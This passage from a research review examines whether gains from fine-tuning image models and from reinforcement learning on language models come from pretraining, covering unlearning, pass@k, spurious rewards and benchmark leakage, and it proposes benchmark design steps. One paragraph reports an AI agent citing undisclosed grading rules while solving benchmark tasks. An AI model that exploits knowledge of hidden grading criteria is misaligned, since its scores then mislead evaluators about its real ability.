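The PACS sketches provide the best evidence that the knowledge was still there. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, which contains very few drawings, the altered model recognised 71.1% of the sketches, compared with 75.9% for the original CLIP after the same fine-tuning. Training on photographs of objects can help with sketches, but new learning in five passes through the data is unlikely to explain a gain of 41 points. More probably, unlearning had disturbed the features that CLIP uses for sketches, and fine-tuning restored them. CoOp and CLIP-Adapter, which leave the image network's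 weights almost untouched, stayed at 32.2% and 31.2%, as this explanation predicts. DANN, which retrains the whole network, also stayed low, at 32.5%, but it did poorly on these sketches with the original CLIP too (58.7%).

Research on unlearning has found the same behaviour. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), fine-tuning on unrelated data brought back erased concepts and moved the weights almost straight back along the path of the erasure. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes models that recover forgotten content after training on harmless data, which a model retrained without that content ideally would not do.

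Unlearning does not always lead to suppression, though. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators that had unlearned a class with generators retrained without it, giving both a brief period of relearning. Every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten class than the retrained one on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. Son and colleagues could not check which case theirs resembled, because retraining CLIP from scratch for comparison was too expensive. The PACS sketches suggest that it was closer to the face generators.

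The paper's own method, CLIP-DCA, did best after unlearning, with 42.2% on ImageNet-Sketch and 62.2% on ImageNet-R. It trains the image network to recognise styles and then trains the classifier to ignore them. Averaged over the 33 datasets, it scored 52.1%, compared with 43.6% for fine-tuning on ImageNet alone. However, CLIP-DCA also used the 595,000 captioned images. Fine-tuning with the same images reached 49.0%, so CLIP-DCA's advantage in a fair comparison is about three points.

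Even that advantage may come partly from pretraining. CLIP-DCA learns its styles from 4,096 pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 3 in 512 styles, including charcoal sketches, cartoons and line drawings. The generator can produce these styles only because its training data included such images. So after Son and colleagues tried to remove a model's knowledge of drawings, their method reintroduced some of it through the generated pictures.

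### Kitchens, cartoons and electric motors

The benchmark in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* includes tasks on which general pretraining is weak even without unlearning. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ERM and eight specialised methods on data that combine, for example, video with sound. They trained 7,402 networks, using the same splits and tuning procedure for every method. On two of the datasets, they also tested without adaptation CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images.

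EPIC-Kitchens contains first-person video of eight kinds of action in three kitchens. HAC shows seven actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters. The table gives average accuracy on the held-out domain. The adapted models use both video and sound.

| Model | EPIC-Kitchens | HAC |
|---|---|---|
| Best zero-shot model | 39.7 | 91.1 |
| ERM | 59.8 | 68.9 |
| Best specialised method | 64.9 | 71.0 |
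| Upper-bound model | 71.1 | 92.8 |

On HAC, where the domains differ mostly in visual style, CLIP without adaptation almost matches a model trained on the target domain, and no adapted model comes near CLIP's score. On EPIC-Kitchens, by contrast, ERM beats the best zero-shot model by 20 points, and the best specialised method, MBCD, adds another five points, or 45% of the remaining gap. Training on other kitchens therefore helped in a new kitchen, on a task that general models do badly.

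But the adapted models started from a video network pretrained on Kinetics-400, a large collection of labelled human actions, and a separate sound network, rather than from CLIP or Qwen. Some of the 20 points may come from this more suitable pretraining or from the sound, so the comparison doesn't show how much adaptation would add to a weak pretrained model. The gain from specialised methods also depends on the networks used. When Dong and colleagues switched to two transformer networks, MBCD's lead over ERM on EPIC-Kitchens shrank from 5.1 points to 0.7.

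The most useful result for this question comes from a third dataset, in which the task is to diagnose faults in electric motors from vibration and sound, and the domains are different operating speeds. Dong and colleagues used a small four-layer network, apparently with no pretraining, so there were no pretrained weights to preserve. MOOSA, which also trains the network to translate between vibration and sound and to solve jigsaw puzzles made from the two, averaged 78.2%, compared with 69.9% for ERM. It beat ERM at all four speeds, by 6.8 to 9.1 points.

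A gain of this kind must come from the source data. Generally better training is unlikely to explain it, because a network trained on the target speed already gets 99.9% right, leaving almost no room for improvement on familiar speeds. Still, MOOSA closes only 28% of the gap to 99.9%. MBCD, the best method on EPIC-Kitchens with video and sound, comes last on the motors, below ERM. More varied source data helped far more than any method. Training ERM on three speeds instead of one raised its average from 42.6% to 69.9%, more than three times MOOSA's gain.

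## The same dispute about language models trained by reinforcement learning

Unlike the network that diagnosed faults in motors, which had no pretraining, a language model learning to solve mathematics problems has already been trained on much of the web, including many worked solutions. Researchers call this pretrained model the base model and often train it further by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem, the program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

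GRPO, a common algorithm for this, compares the attempts at one problem with each other. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its weight in training is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

When two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. When all eight are wrong, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns only from problems it already sometimes solves. This raises the question of whether such training adds ability or only makes the model more often produce answers it could already produce after pretraining.

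### Counting solved problems over many attempts

Accuracy on a single attempt can't answer this, because it rises in either case. Researchers therefore also measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Drawing exactly $k$ attempts would give a noisy estimate, so they draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute for each problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

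The subtracted ratio is the share of possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain no correct attempt. If a model gets 2 of 10 attempts right, its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@3 is $1 - 56/120$, or 53%.

Suppose a base model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Training raises A to 90% and leaves B at 2%, so average pass@1 rises from 16% to 46%. But given 256 attempts, both models will almost certainly solve both problems, so the gain disappears. Training has made the model more reliable on a problem it could already solve. If the base model had never solved B and the trained model solved it on 2% of attempts, the gain would remain at large $k$. The base model's pass@k at large $k$ therefore estimates what pretraining alone makes possible, much as CLIP's zero-shot accuracy does.

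*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, a base model solved 23 at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

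They also tracked one model, Qwen2.5-7B, during GRPO training. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 on the training problems, held-out problems from the same collection, and the standard benchmark MATH-500.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
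| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the model had gained 15 points at $k=1$ on held-out problems and lost less than one point at $k=256$, which is good evidence that most of the gain was in reliability. The next 300 steps added 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the held-out ones, and held-out pass@256 fell by another 4.4 points. Much of the later loss therefore looks like overfitting.

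The claim that base models overtake trained ones is less well supported. All six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared beat the base model on MATH-500 at $k=256$, though by no more than 1.2 points. One of them, Reinforce++, was about half a point ahead on all three sets of problems.

A model trained on solutions written by a stronger model kept scoring clearly higher than its base model as $k$ grew. The measure can therefore detect new ability when training adds it from an outside source.

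### Random rewards and remembered problems

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities, it might work even when the rewards carry little information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five kinds of reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| Reward for an attempt | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
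|---|---|
| Correct answer | +29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| Agreement with a wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Random, with probability one half | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | +13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. They rarely helped models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

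Shao and colleagues attribute much of the effect to a habit from pretraining. Before the extra training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code, and those answers were right far more often than the rest. Training with random rewards raised that share to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any extra training.

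A rule in GRPO may explain how random rewards strengthen a habit. The algorithm stops raising a word's probability once it exceeds about 1.2 times its starting value, but it can still lower it. Under random rewards, a word that passes this limit therefore tends to be pushed back down. A word that starts at 85% can't reach its limit, which would be 102%, so it avoids this downward push and its probability tends to drift upwards.

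Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, accept this mechanism but argue that it mainly strengthens memorised answers. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the exact wording of 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

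Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, with 5 or 10 steps, and trained Qwen on 700 of each length. Training with correct rewards steadily improved its results on the 300 held-out problems, until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the base model. Random rewards gave no reliable gain. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 had leaked into Qwen's training data, and that training with correct rewards can teach a model more than recall. However, 16 attempts are too few to show what the base model could eventually do.

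The evidence that leakage explains the whole effect of random rewards is weaker. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that MATH-500 and Minerva-Math, another benchmark, had the largest changes under such rewards. But in Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen completed only 0.37% of the Minerva problems. They also found that much of Qwen's apparent gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the chat format used in the test, since the base model did far better without that format. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, calls the cause an open question.

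Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, have since found that training with random rewards can improve scores on newly generated problems. They used successive checkpoints of OLMo-2, a model with public training data, and trained two of them on the same attempts with the same random rewards. The earlier checkpoint came from the end of general pretraining, and the later one from shortly after the developers switched to a more selective, task-focused mixture of data. When the later checkpoint had written the attempts, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. When the earlier checkpoint had written them, the average gains were 0.6 and 4.5 points, but in one of 16 runs the later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80%. Results varied so much between runs that a smaller study could easily miss the effect.

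In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random text. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never exceeded 23% when they removed it. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained anything about the right answers, so the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had. A large gain on unseen problems can therefore come from pretraining even without a leak.

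### Lucky guesses and too much training

One objection to Yue and colleagues is that pass@k at large $k$ gives credit for lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that reinforcement learning makes correct reasoning more common and lucky guesses rarer, and that it can extend what a model can solve.

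Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about lucky guesses and read the solutions to problems that the models solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, where guessing matters more, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The pattern remained after they removed 12 AIME problems that were easy to guess, and it appeared in programming, where a guess almost never passes every test. Lucky guesses probably exaggerate the base models' results on AIME but can't explain the general pattern.

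Leakage of test problems into the training data could also exaggerate base models' pass@k scores at large $k$. Given 60% of a problem's text, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest for 21% of the problems in MATH-500 and 13% of those in AIME 2024. If a base model has memorised some solutions, its pass@k partly measures recall, so a model trained from it by reinforcement learning can fall behind at large $k$ without having lost the ability to reason.

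Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer a different reply. If a model solves a problem on a fraction $p$ of attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts (pass@$k$) is $1-(1-p)^k$. For $p = 1/8$ and $k = 256$, this differs from 1 by about one part in $10^{15}$. Further training on such a problem can't raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions that the model tries on other problems. In their experiment, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Average pass@256 could therefore fall even if the model had gained new abilities.

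Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times, and found that training made some of them solvable. But some of these successes may be due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, and may then succeed in the next 256 without having changed.

When the model was updated only on problems where all eight of its current attempts had failed, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. That is better evidence against a fixed ceiling. But when every attempt is wrong, an update can only make those wrong attempts less likely, so the gain may come from trying more varied solutions.

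The trained models may have needed more training. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues' work on prolonged training (ProRL), which argues that longer training expands the range of problems a model can solve and keeps the model ahead of its base version. But longer training can't be enough on its own, because it lowered pass@256 in both Yue's and Chen's experiments. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), adding teacher guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit raised both pass@1 and pass@256. That guidance brings in outside knowledge, so the result is closer to learning from a stronger model's solutions than to discovery by trial and error.

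Researchers even disagree about how to interpret a rise in pass@$k$ at large $k$. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) reports that during training of a small OLMo-2 model, pass@1 on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. By Yue and colleagues' criterion, the rise in pass@256 would count as a small expansion of ability. Bangera and Gupta instead conclude that the model already had the knowledge, partly because its internal signals of reasoning mistakes hardly changed.

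### New skills made from old ones

A more precise test is to teach a model the parts of a skill but not their combination. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model to predict the results of individual string transformations, $f$ and $g$. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to apply one transformation to the result of the other, and this ability transferred to new settings. Because they controlled which functions the model knew, they could be fairly sure it had not remembered the combinations.

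*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* controlled the whole pretraining distribution, which consisted of chains of symbol-rewriting steps. After reinforcement learning, the model solved held-out problems that the base model rarely solved even when given far more attempts. This result is the hardest to reconcile with Yue and colleagues' account, although it comes from an artificial task.

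Similar signs appear in more ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems joined in pairs and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% after training on single problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Training carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to solution structures absent from training.

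Other experiments found more limited generalisation. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended two-part problems to chains of three to five parts, but only if the model had first been trained on worked two-part examples. Without these, it gained nothing, even though it could already do each part. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found weak transfer to tasks that needed an operation the model had never been trained to perform.

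*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) attributes the disagreement to differences in what the base model can do before this training. If the model already produces complete solutions, training makes them more frequent. If it knows the parts but rarely combines them, training can teach the combination, provided that a complete solution turns up often enough to earn a reward. If it lacks some of the parts, it usually has to learn them from other data first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some checkpoints that had mastered every part didn't improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A few worked examples of the combination were enough to get learning started.

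This fits most of the results, including the failure in *Select and Improve*. It also means that reinforcement learning can add ability and still depend heavily on pretraining. A model that learns to combine $f$ and $g$ has gained a new ability, but it had to know both functions first.

### Test sets inside base models

All these comparisons are harder to interpret if the base model has seen the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examined four public base models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set, with their correct answers. A question counted as leaked only if the text matched completely, which makes this stricter than Wu and colleagues' test, where the model sees part of the question.

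ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had the most leaked questions. The "Anti-Hack" score measures the effect of leaks by counting every leaked question as wrong. On this score, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, taking it from first to last of the four models, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The last column shows ERNIE's accuracy on the questions that did not leak, calculated by dividing its Anti-Hack score by the share of questions that did not leak.

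| Benchmark | Questions leaked | Score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86 |

ERNIE did almost as well on the questions it hadn't recited. The Anti-Hack score therefore greatly understates its ability on these benchmarks, and last place doesn't show that it is the weakest model. But those questions may also have leaked undetected, and HumanEval has only six of them. As with test images copied into LAION, finding a leak is much easier than measuring how much it raised the score.

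None of the four models reproduced any MATH-500 problem. This is reassuring for future experiments on this benchmark, although a model may have memorised a problem without reproducing it unprompted.

Leaks can also occur after pretraining. The same study checked whether Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned undisclosed grading rules while solving tasks in a benchmark for software agents. An automatic judge found such mentions in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the model's predecessor. A comparison with the base model would count this kind of recall as a gain from later training.

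### Problems that nobody had solved

Testing models on open problems avoids leaked answers, because no training set could have contained the proofs. AI systems solved a number of these problems in 2026, which rules out the simplest sceptical view, that models only retrieve solutions they have read. The pretraining data may still have contained every technique that a proof uses, in which case only the combination is new.

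A proof does not show which stage of training gave the model the ability to find it. Suppose a base model would produce a valid proof once in a million attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to once in a thousand. With a million attempts and a program to check them, the base model would have a 63% chance of finding a proof, and the trained model would almost certainly find one. The proof would be equally new either way. AI proofs of open problems are therefore compatible with both Yue and colleagues' view and the view that reinforcement learning creates new skills.

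To tell these apart, researchers would have to give the base model the same tools, checker and number of attempts as the trained one. Lucky guesses would matter much less than on AIME, because a proof checker examines every step, not only a final number. If the trained model succeeded repeatedly and the base model never did, that would be good evidence of added ability, at least for that number of attempts. Both models would need to have finished training before anyone published the proof, since it may be in the training data of later models.

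## How a benchmark can separate the two kinds of gain

A fair test of a trained language model gives its base model the same tools and the same number of attempts. Benchmarks for adapted image classifiers need similar comparisons, which a single leaderboard score can't provide.

Another example with the imaginary algorithms Retain and Transfer shows why. Suppose that the pretrained network already recognises two-thirds of the target images. After training, ERM still recognises 80% of those images and has learned from the source data to recognise 10% of the others, so it scores 56.7%. Retain still recognises 95% of the first group and learns to recognise the same 10% of the others as ERM. Transfer still recognises only 80% of the first group but learns to recognise 40% of the others. Retain and Transfer both score 66.7%, ten points above ERM, so they would tie on a leaderboard, even though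 Retain's whole gain comes from better use of the pretrained weights and Transfer's from the source data. A benchmark designer can distinguish the two kinds of gain in seven steps.

### Step 1: say whether the claim is about the method or the whole system

The claim "This classifier recognises sketches" is about a system whose performance depends on the weights, the source data and the adaptation method. Sketches in the pretraining data don't undermine that claim as long as they aren't copies of the test images. Someone who only needs to classify these sketches can choose either Retain or Transfer.

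To support the claim that a method learns something from photographs and paintings that carries over to sketches, researchers have to hold the pretrained weights constant and show that the gain depends on the source data. They should also say which training data they mean when they call the sketches out-of-distribution.

This step takes no extra work, but it is easy to get wrong. If researchers run a new method on CLIP and compare it with older scores from an ImageNet ResNet-50, they have compared two systems, even if the paper's title describes a comparison of methods. A claim about a system needs only steps 2 and 7 below. The other steps are for claims about methods.

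### Step 2: fix the weights and report four reference scores

Every method should get the same starting weights, data splits and amount of tuning. Dong and colleagues, for example, tried each method with its default settings and ten randomly drawn ones, chose the settings that did best on held-out source data, and retrained with those settings using two more random seeds.

A benchmark should report each method's result alongside zero-shot accuracy and the scores of linear probing, ordinary fine-tuning with ERM, and an upper-bound model. The first two show how much pretraining provides, and the last indicates the room for improvement.

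In the invented example, zero-shot accuracy is 66.7%, so neither algorithm is more accurate than the network it started from. A table of gains over ERM would not have shown this.

Comparing a gain with the upper bound can also change how large it looks. On video and sound from the first kitchen in EPIC-Kitchens, Dong and colleagues got 57.5% with ERM and 60.2% with the upper-bound model. The specialised method MBCD gained only 1.9 points over ERM, but that was 69% of the gap between ERM and the upper bound. In the third kitchen, it gained 5.0 points, which was 31% of the gap.

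The zero-shot score needs no training and the probe trains one layer, but the upper bound requires labelled target images and another tuned model for each target. The main danger is a bad reference model. A poorly fitted probe understates how useful the pretrained features are, and an upper-bound model damaged by fine-tuning can score below the methods it is supposed to bound. Benchmark designers can reduce the risk of this damage by training the upper-bound model with the best method in the comparison as well as with ERM. For camera-trap images, they should also keep pictures taken in quick succession on the same side of the split.

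### Step 3: change the weights and see how the gain changes

With only one set of weights, we can't tell whether a method's gain depends on what those weights contain. So the designer repeats the comparison with several sets and, where there is enough data, from random weights. Let $A_m(w)$ be the target accuracy of method $m$ when it starts from weights $w$. Its gain over ERM is

$$G_m(w) = A_m(w) - A_{\text{ERM}}(w).$$

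If weights $w_1$ hold more information about the target than weights $w_2$, the quantity of interest is the difference of differences,

$$D_m = G_m(w_1) - G_m(w_2).$$

Statisticians call this an interaction between method and weights. A positive value means the method gains more when the weights already contain more information about the target.

The table continues the invented example, with the same preservation and learning rates throughout.

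| Starting weights | Target images already recognised (%) | ERM | Retain | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.7 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Weaker on the target | 40 | 38 | 44 | 56 |
| Random | 0 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

Retain's gain falls from 10 points in the first row to 6 in the second, so its difference of differences is +4. Transfer's gain rises from 10 points to 18, so its difference of differences is −8. Starting from random weights, Retain gains nothing and Transfer gains 30 points.

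Real values are much noisier, because each one combines four measured accuracies. If the errors are independent, the error of the result is the square root of the sum of their squares. Yu and colleagues report accuracies with supervised and MoCo-v2 weights for RSC, a method that suppresses a network's strongest features. From these accuracies, the difference of differences on NICO++ is −2.5 points, with an error of about 0.6. On PACS, it is −2.1 points with an error of 2.1, so the true value could easily be zero. Small datasets like PACS therefore need many more repeated runs before this step is useful.

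Comparing gains in percentage points can also mislead when the baselines are far apart. Suppose a method always removes half of ERM's errors. If ERM scores 90% from one set of weights and 60% from another, the method gains 5 points in the first case and 20 in the second. The difference of differences is −15, although the method works equally well in both cases. Also reporting how much of the gap to the upper-bound model the method closes, as a share, makes this mistake easier to spot.

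A change in the gain between two sets of pretrained weights does not prove leakage, because the weights usually differ in more than their exposure to the target in pretraining. The best comparison uses the same network and keeps the training recipes as similar as possible.

Training from scratch takes more compute. Yu and colleagues used 60,000 steps, compared with 15,000 on DomainNet and 10,000 on NICO++ when starting from pretrained weights. The result also favours methods such as Mixup that counteract overfitting, so it needs careful interpretation.

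### Step 4: split the test images by coverage and match them for difficulty

In the invented example, the tie between Retain and Transfer disappears when the test images are split by whether the pretrained network recognised them, which requires no new training. On the recognised images, ERM and Transfer score 80% and Retain scores 95%. On the rest, ERM and Retain score 10% and Transfer scores 40%.

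For real benchmarks, nobody knows exactly which images pretraining covered. The alignment score of Teterwak and colleagues, which measures how well CLIP matches an image to its correct label, is a practical substitute for that knowledge. They published the scores, so other researchers can choose their own threshold, ideally before seeing how any adapted model performs.

Poorly covered images also tend to be harder, so the two groups need matching. A designer can pair each poorly covered image with a well-covered one that has the same class, an object of similar size and a checked label. Matching by class is especially important for TerraIncognita, where the well-aligned and poorly aligned images show different mixes of animals. If the matching has worked, an upper-bound model should do about equally well on both groups.

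VLCS comes close to this without any matching. The upper-bound model of Teterwak and colleagues scored 93.8% on the in-pretraining images in VLCS and 92.4% on the out-of-pretraining images, while zero-shot CLIP fell from 95.9% to 80.2%. CLIPood beat ERM by 7.2 points on the first group and 4.3 on the second. On the second group, ERM scored 76.4%, zero-shot CLIP 80.2% and CLIPood 80.7%, so nearly all of the 4.3 points came from avoiding the damage that ERM did. The split needs to be read together with the zero-shot score, because the split alone would suggest that CLIPood had learned from the source domains, since more than half of its gain over ERM remained where pretraining was weaker.

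This step requires human checking and shrinks the test set, because it removes images without a partner. It fails if the two groups still differ in some way that nobody measured, such as clutter or unusual poses. Selecting images by one model's errors also favours any change to that model, so the selection should use a different model.

### Step 5: remove the target domain and pretrain again

When the pretraining data are public, researchers can change the coverage directly. They train a classifier to find images from the target domain, remove those images, and pretrain one network on the rest. They pretrain a second network on the same number of images, including some from the target domain, then adapt both networks with ERM and with each method under test. The difference of differences is then much easier to interpret, because both networks have the same architecture and training procedure.

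Suppose this lowers the share of target images that the pretrained network recognises in the invented example from 66.7% to 20%. ERM then scores 24%, Retain 27% and Transfer 48%. Retain's gain over ERM falls from 10 points to 3, while Transfer's rises to 24.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues built filtered versions of LAION that already provide most of what this experiment needs. The best pair is probably their set of natural images and the set in which they replaced 13 million of those images with renditions, because the two differ in little else.

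Training each of these models took several days on a machine with four or eight A100 processors. Hand-labelling the images also took substantial work, although a rough classifier suggested the labels and a person then checked 25 images at a time. Anyone who wants to study photographs and renditions can avoid most of this work, because the researchers planned to release the datasets and the trained models. They would then only need to adapt two existing models with the methods in question, which an ordinary university group has the resources to do.

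Other domains, such as the images of one hospital, still require the full compute of pretraining again, and it may be impossible to build a good enough classifier for them. Unlearning takes less compute than pretraining again, but the experiment by Son and colleagues suggests that it may only suppress the knowledge it is meant to remove.

### Step 6: build shifts that are unlikely to be on the web

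Benchmark designers can create test images that the pretraining data are unlikely to contain, instead of removing a domain from those data. Three recent benchmarks are relevant, but only one was designed for this.

ImageNet-C, an older benchmark, adds blur, noise and similar corruptions to ImageNet photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found images with such corruptions in LAION, so they invented six stranger corruptions for *LAION-C*. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, for example, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. LAION-C applies each corruption at five levels of intensity to 273 photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as dog or boat, which makes about 131,000 images.

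The evidence that LAION-C's images are new to web-trained models is reasonable but not conclusive. Using CLIP features, the researchers measured a Fréchet distance of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. They also point out that models do worse on LAION-C, but a distortion can be difficult without being new, and they chose distortions partly because models found them hard. Photographic mosaics and glitch art exist on the web, so searching LAION for them would be a useful check.

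LAION-C includes a good upper bound. Li and colleagues took a large CLIP model already fine-tuned on ImageNet and trained it further on 336,000 images with the same distortions. Its average accuracy over the six distortions rose from 57% to 88%, so most of the images still contain enough information to be classified. A study with 19 people also measured difficulty in a way that doesn't depend on any model's pretraining. The best models matched or beat the best human observers on most distortions.

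To test an adaptation method, a designer could adapt a model on undistorted ImageNet photographs and compare its gain over ERM on LAION-C with its gain on ImageNet-C. If the gains are about the same at equal difficulty, earlier exposure to the distortion is an unlikely explanation. But the method may still have learned nothing from the source data. Suppose the pretrained network recognises half of the distorted images because its features are generally good. Retain would still gain 7.5 points over ERM by preserving that ability, and Transfer would gain 15. New distortions alone can't separate preserving good features from learning new ones, which requires the weaker or random weights of step 3.

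Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, control the strength of a shift. They use Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to produce pictures of 100 ImageNet classes under 14 shifts, including cartoon style, tattoo, heavy snow and sandstorm. For each class and shift they train a small set of extra weights $\theta_{\text{shift}}$ and add it to the generator's weights:

$$\theta^{*} = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{shift}}.$$

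Increasing $s$ strengthens the shift. The first quarter of the generation process sets the layout of the picture. The extra weights apply only after that, so the object keeps roughly the same shape as the snow gets deeper.

Strong shifts sometimes destroy the object in an image, so the benchmark also uses a filter with four checks and discards an image when two of them fail. On hand-labelled images, the filter removed 88% of those that no longer showed the right class and wrongly removed 12% of the good ones. A filter based on CLIP's text matching alone wrongly removed 36% of the good images. These tended to be the harder ones, so removing them would have made every model look more robust.

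The strength of a shift can change which model looks best. In the CNS-Bench comparison by Dünkel and colleagues, a standard vision transformer did best on images with a mild painting style but fell behind other networks when the style was strong. A benchmark with only one version of each style would not show this. But cartoons, paintings and snow are common on the web, and the benchmark's image generator learned them from existing images, so CNS-Bench controls how strong a shift is, but not whether it is new. This control could be useful for the matching in step 4, because a designer can adjust the strength of a familiar shift until it is as hard for the upper-bound model as an unfamiliar one.

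One of their results also shows that pretrained weights are hard to compare. They conclude that self-supervised pretraining makes models more robust than supervised pretraining does, because three self-supervised transformers had relative errors between 0.64 and 0.73 and a supervised one had 0.93 (lower is better). But DeiT-3, a supervised transformer of similar size with a more modern training recipe, had 0.61, so the recipe made at least as much difference as whether pretraining used labels.

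*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses existing photographs of everyday and street scenes from four public datasets. Two image-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, score how well each object matches its name. An object goes into the hard group if, for both models, its correct name scores low or a wrong name scores higher. Other models then answer yes-or-no questions about whether the object is in the picture. GPT-4o, for example, answered 92% correctly on ordinary data and 65% on the hard group.

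Using two models to choose the images and different ones for the test reduces the selection problem in step 4. The results also changed little when Lin and colleagues replaced CLIP and BLIP-2 with two other scoring models. Because the categories are common, unfamiliar names can't explain most of the errors.

OODBench is a good source of difficult images, but it doesn't separate poor coverage in the training data from difficulty. It defines an object as OOD if it is unrelated to the main scene or has an unusual form, and a small chair in the background of a street scene is difficult without being new. Prompting Gemini to work step by step also raised its accuracy on the hard group from 64% to 73% without any further training, so it must already have had some of the ability it seemed to lack. The same prompt made GPT-4o slightly worse.

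| Benchmark | What it controls | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-C | how unusual the distortion is, and its intensity | familiarity of the objects; difficulty compared with older tests |
| CNS-Bench | strength of the shift, with class and layout nearly constant | whether pretraining included the style; flaws of generated images |
| OODBench | agreement between two models that the match is poor; common categories | whether the image is unfamiliar or only difficult |

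Newly built shifts can also stop being out-of-distribution once the images are public, because later models may train on them. Li and colleagues ask researchers not to train on their images except for analysis. It would be safer to keep some distortions private and replace them regularly.

### Step 7: make it harder to choose settings on the test data

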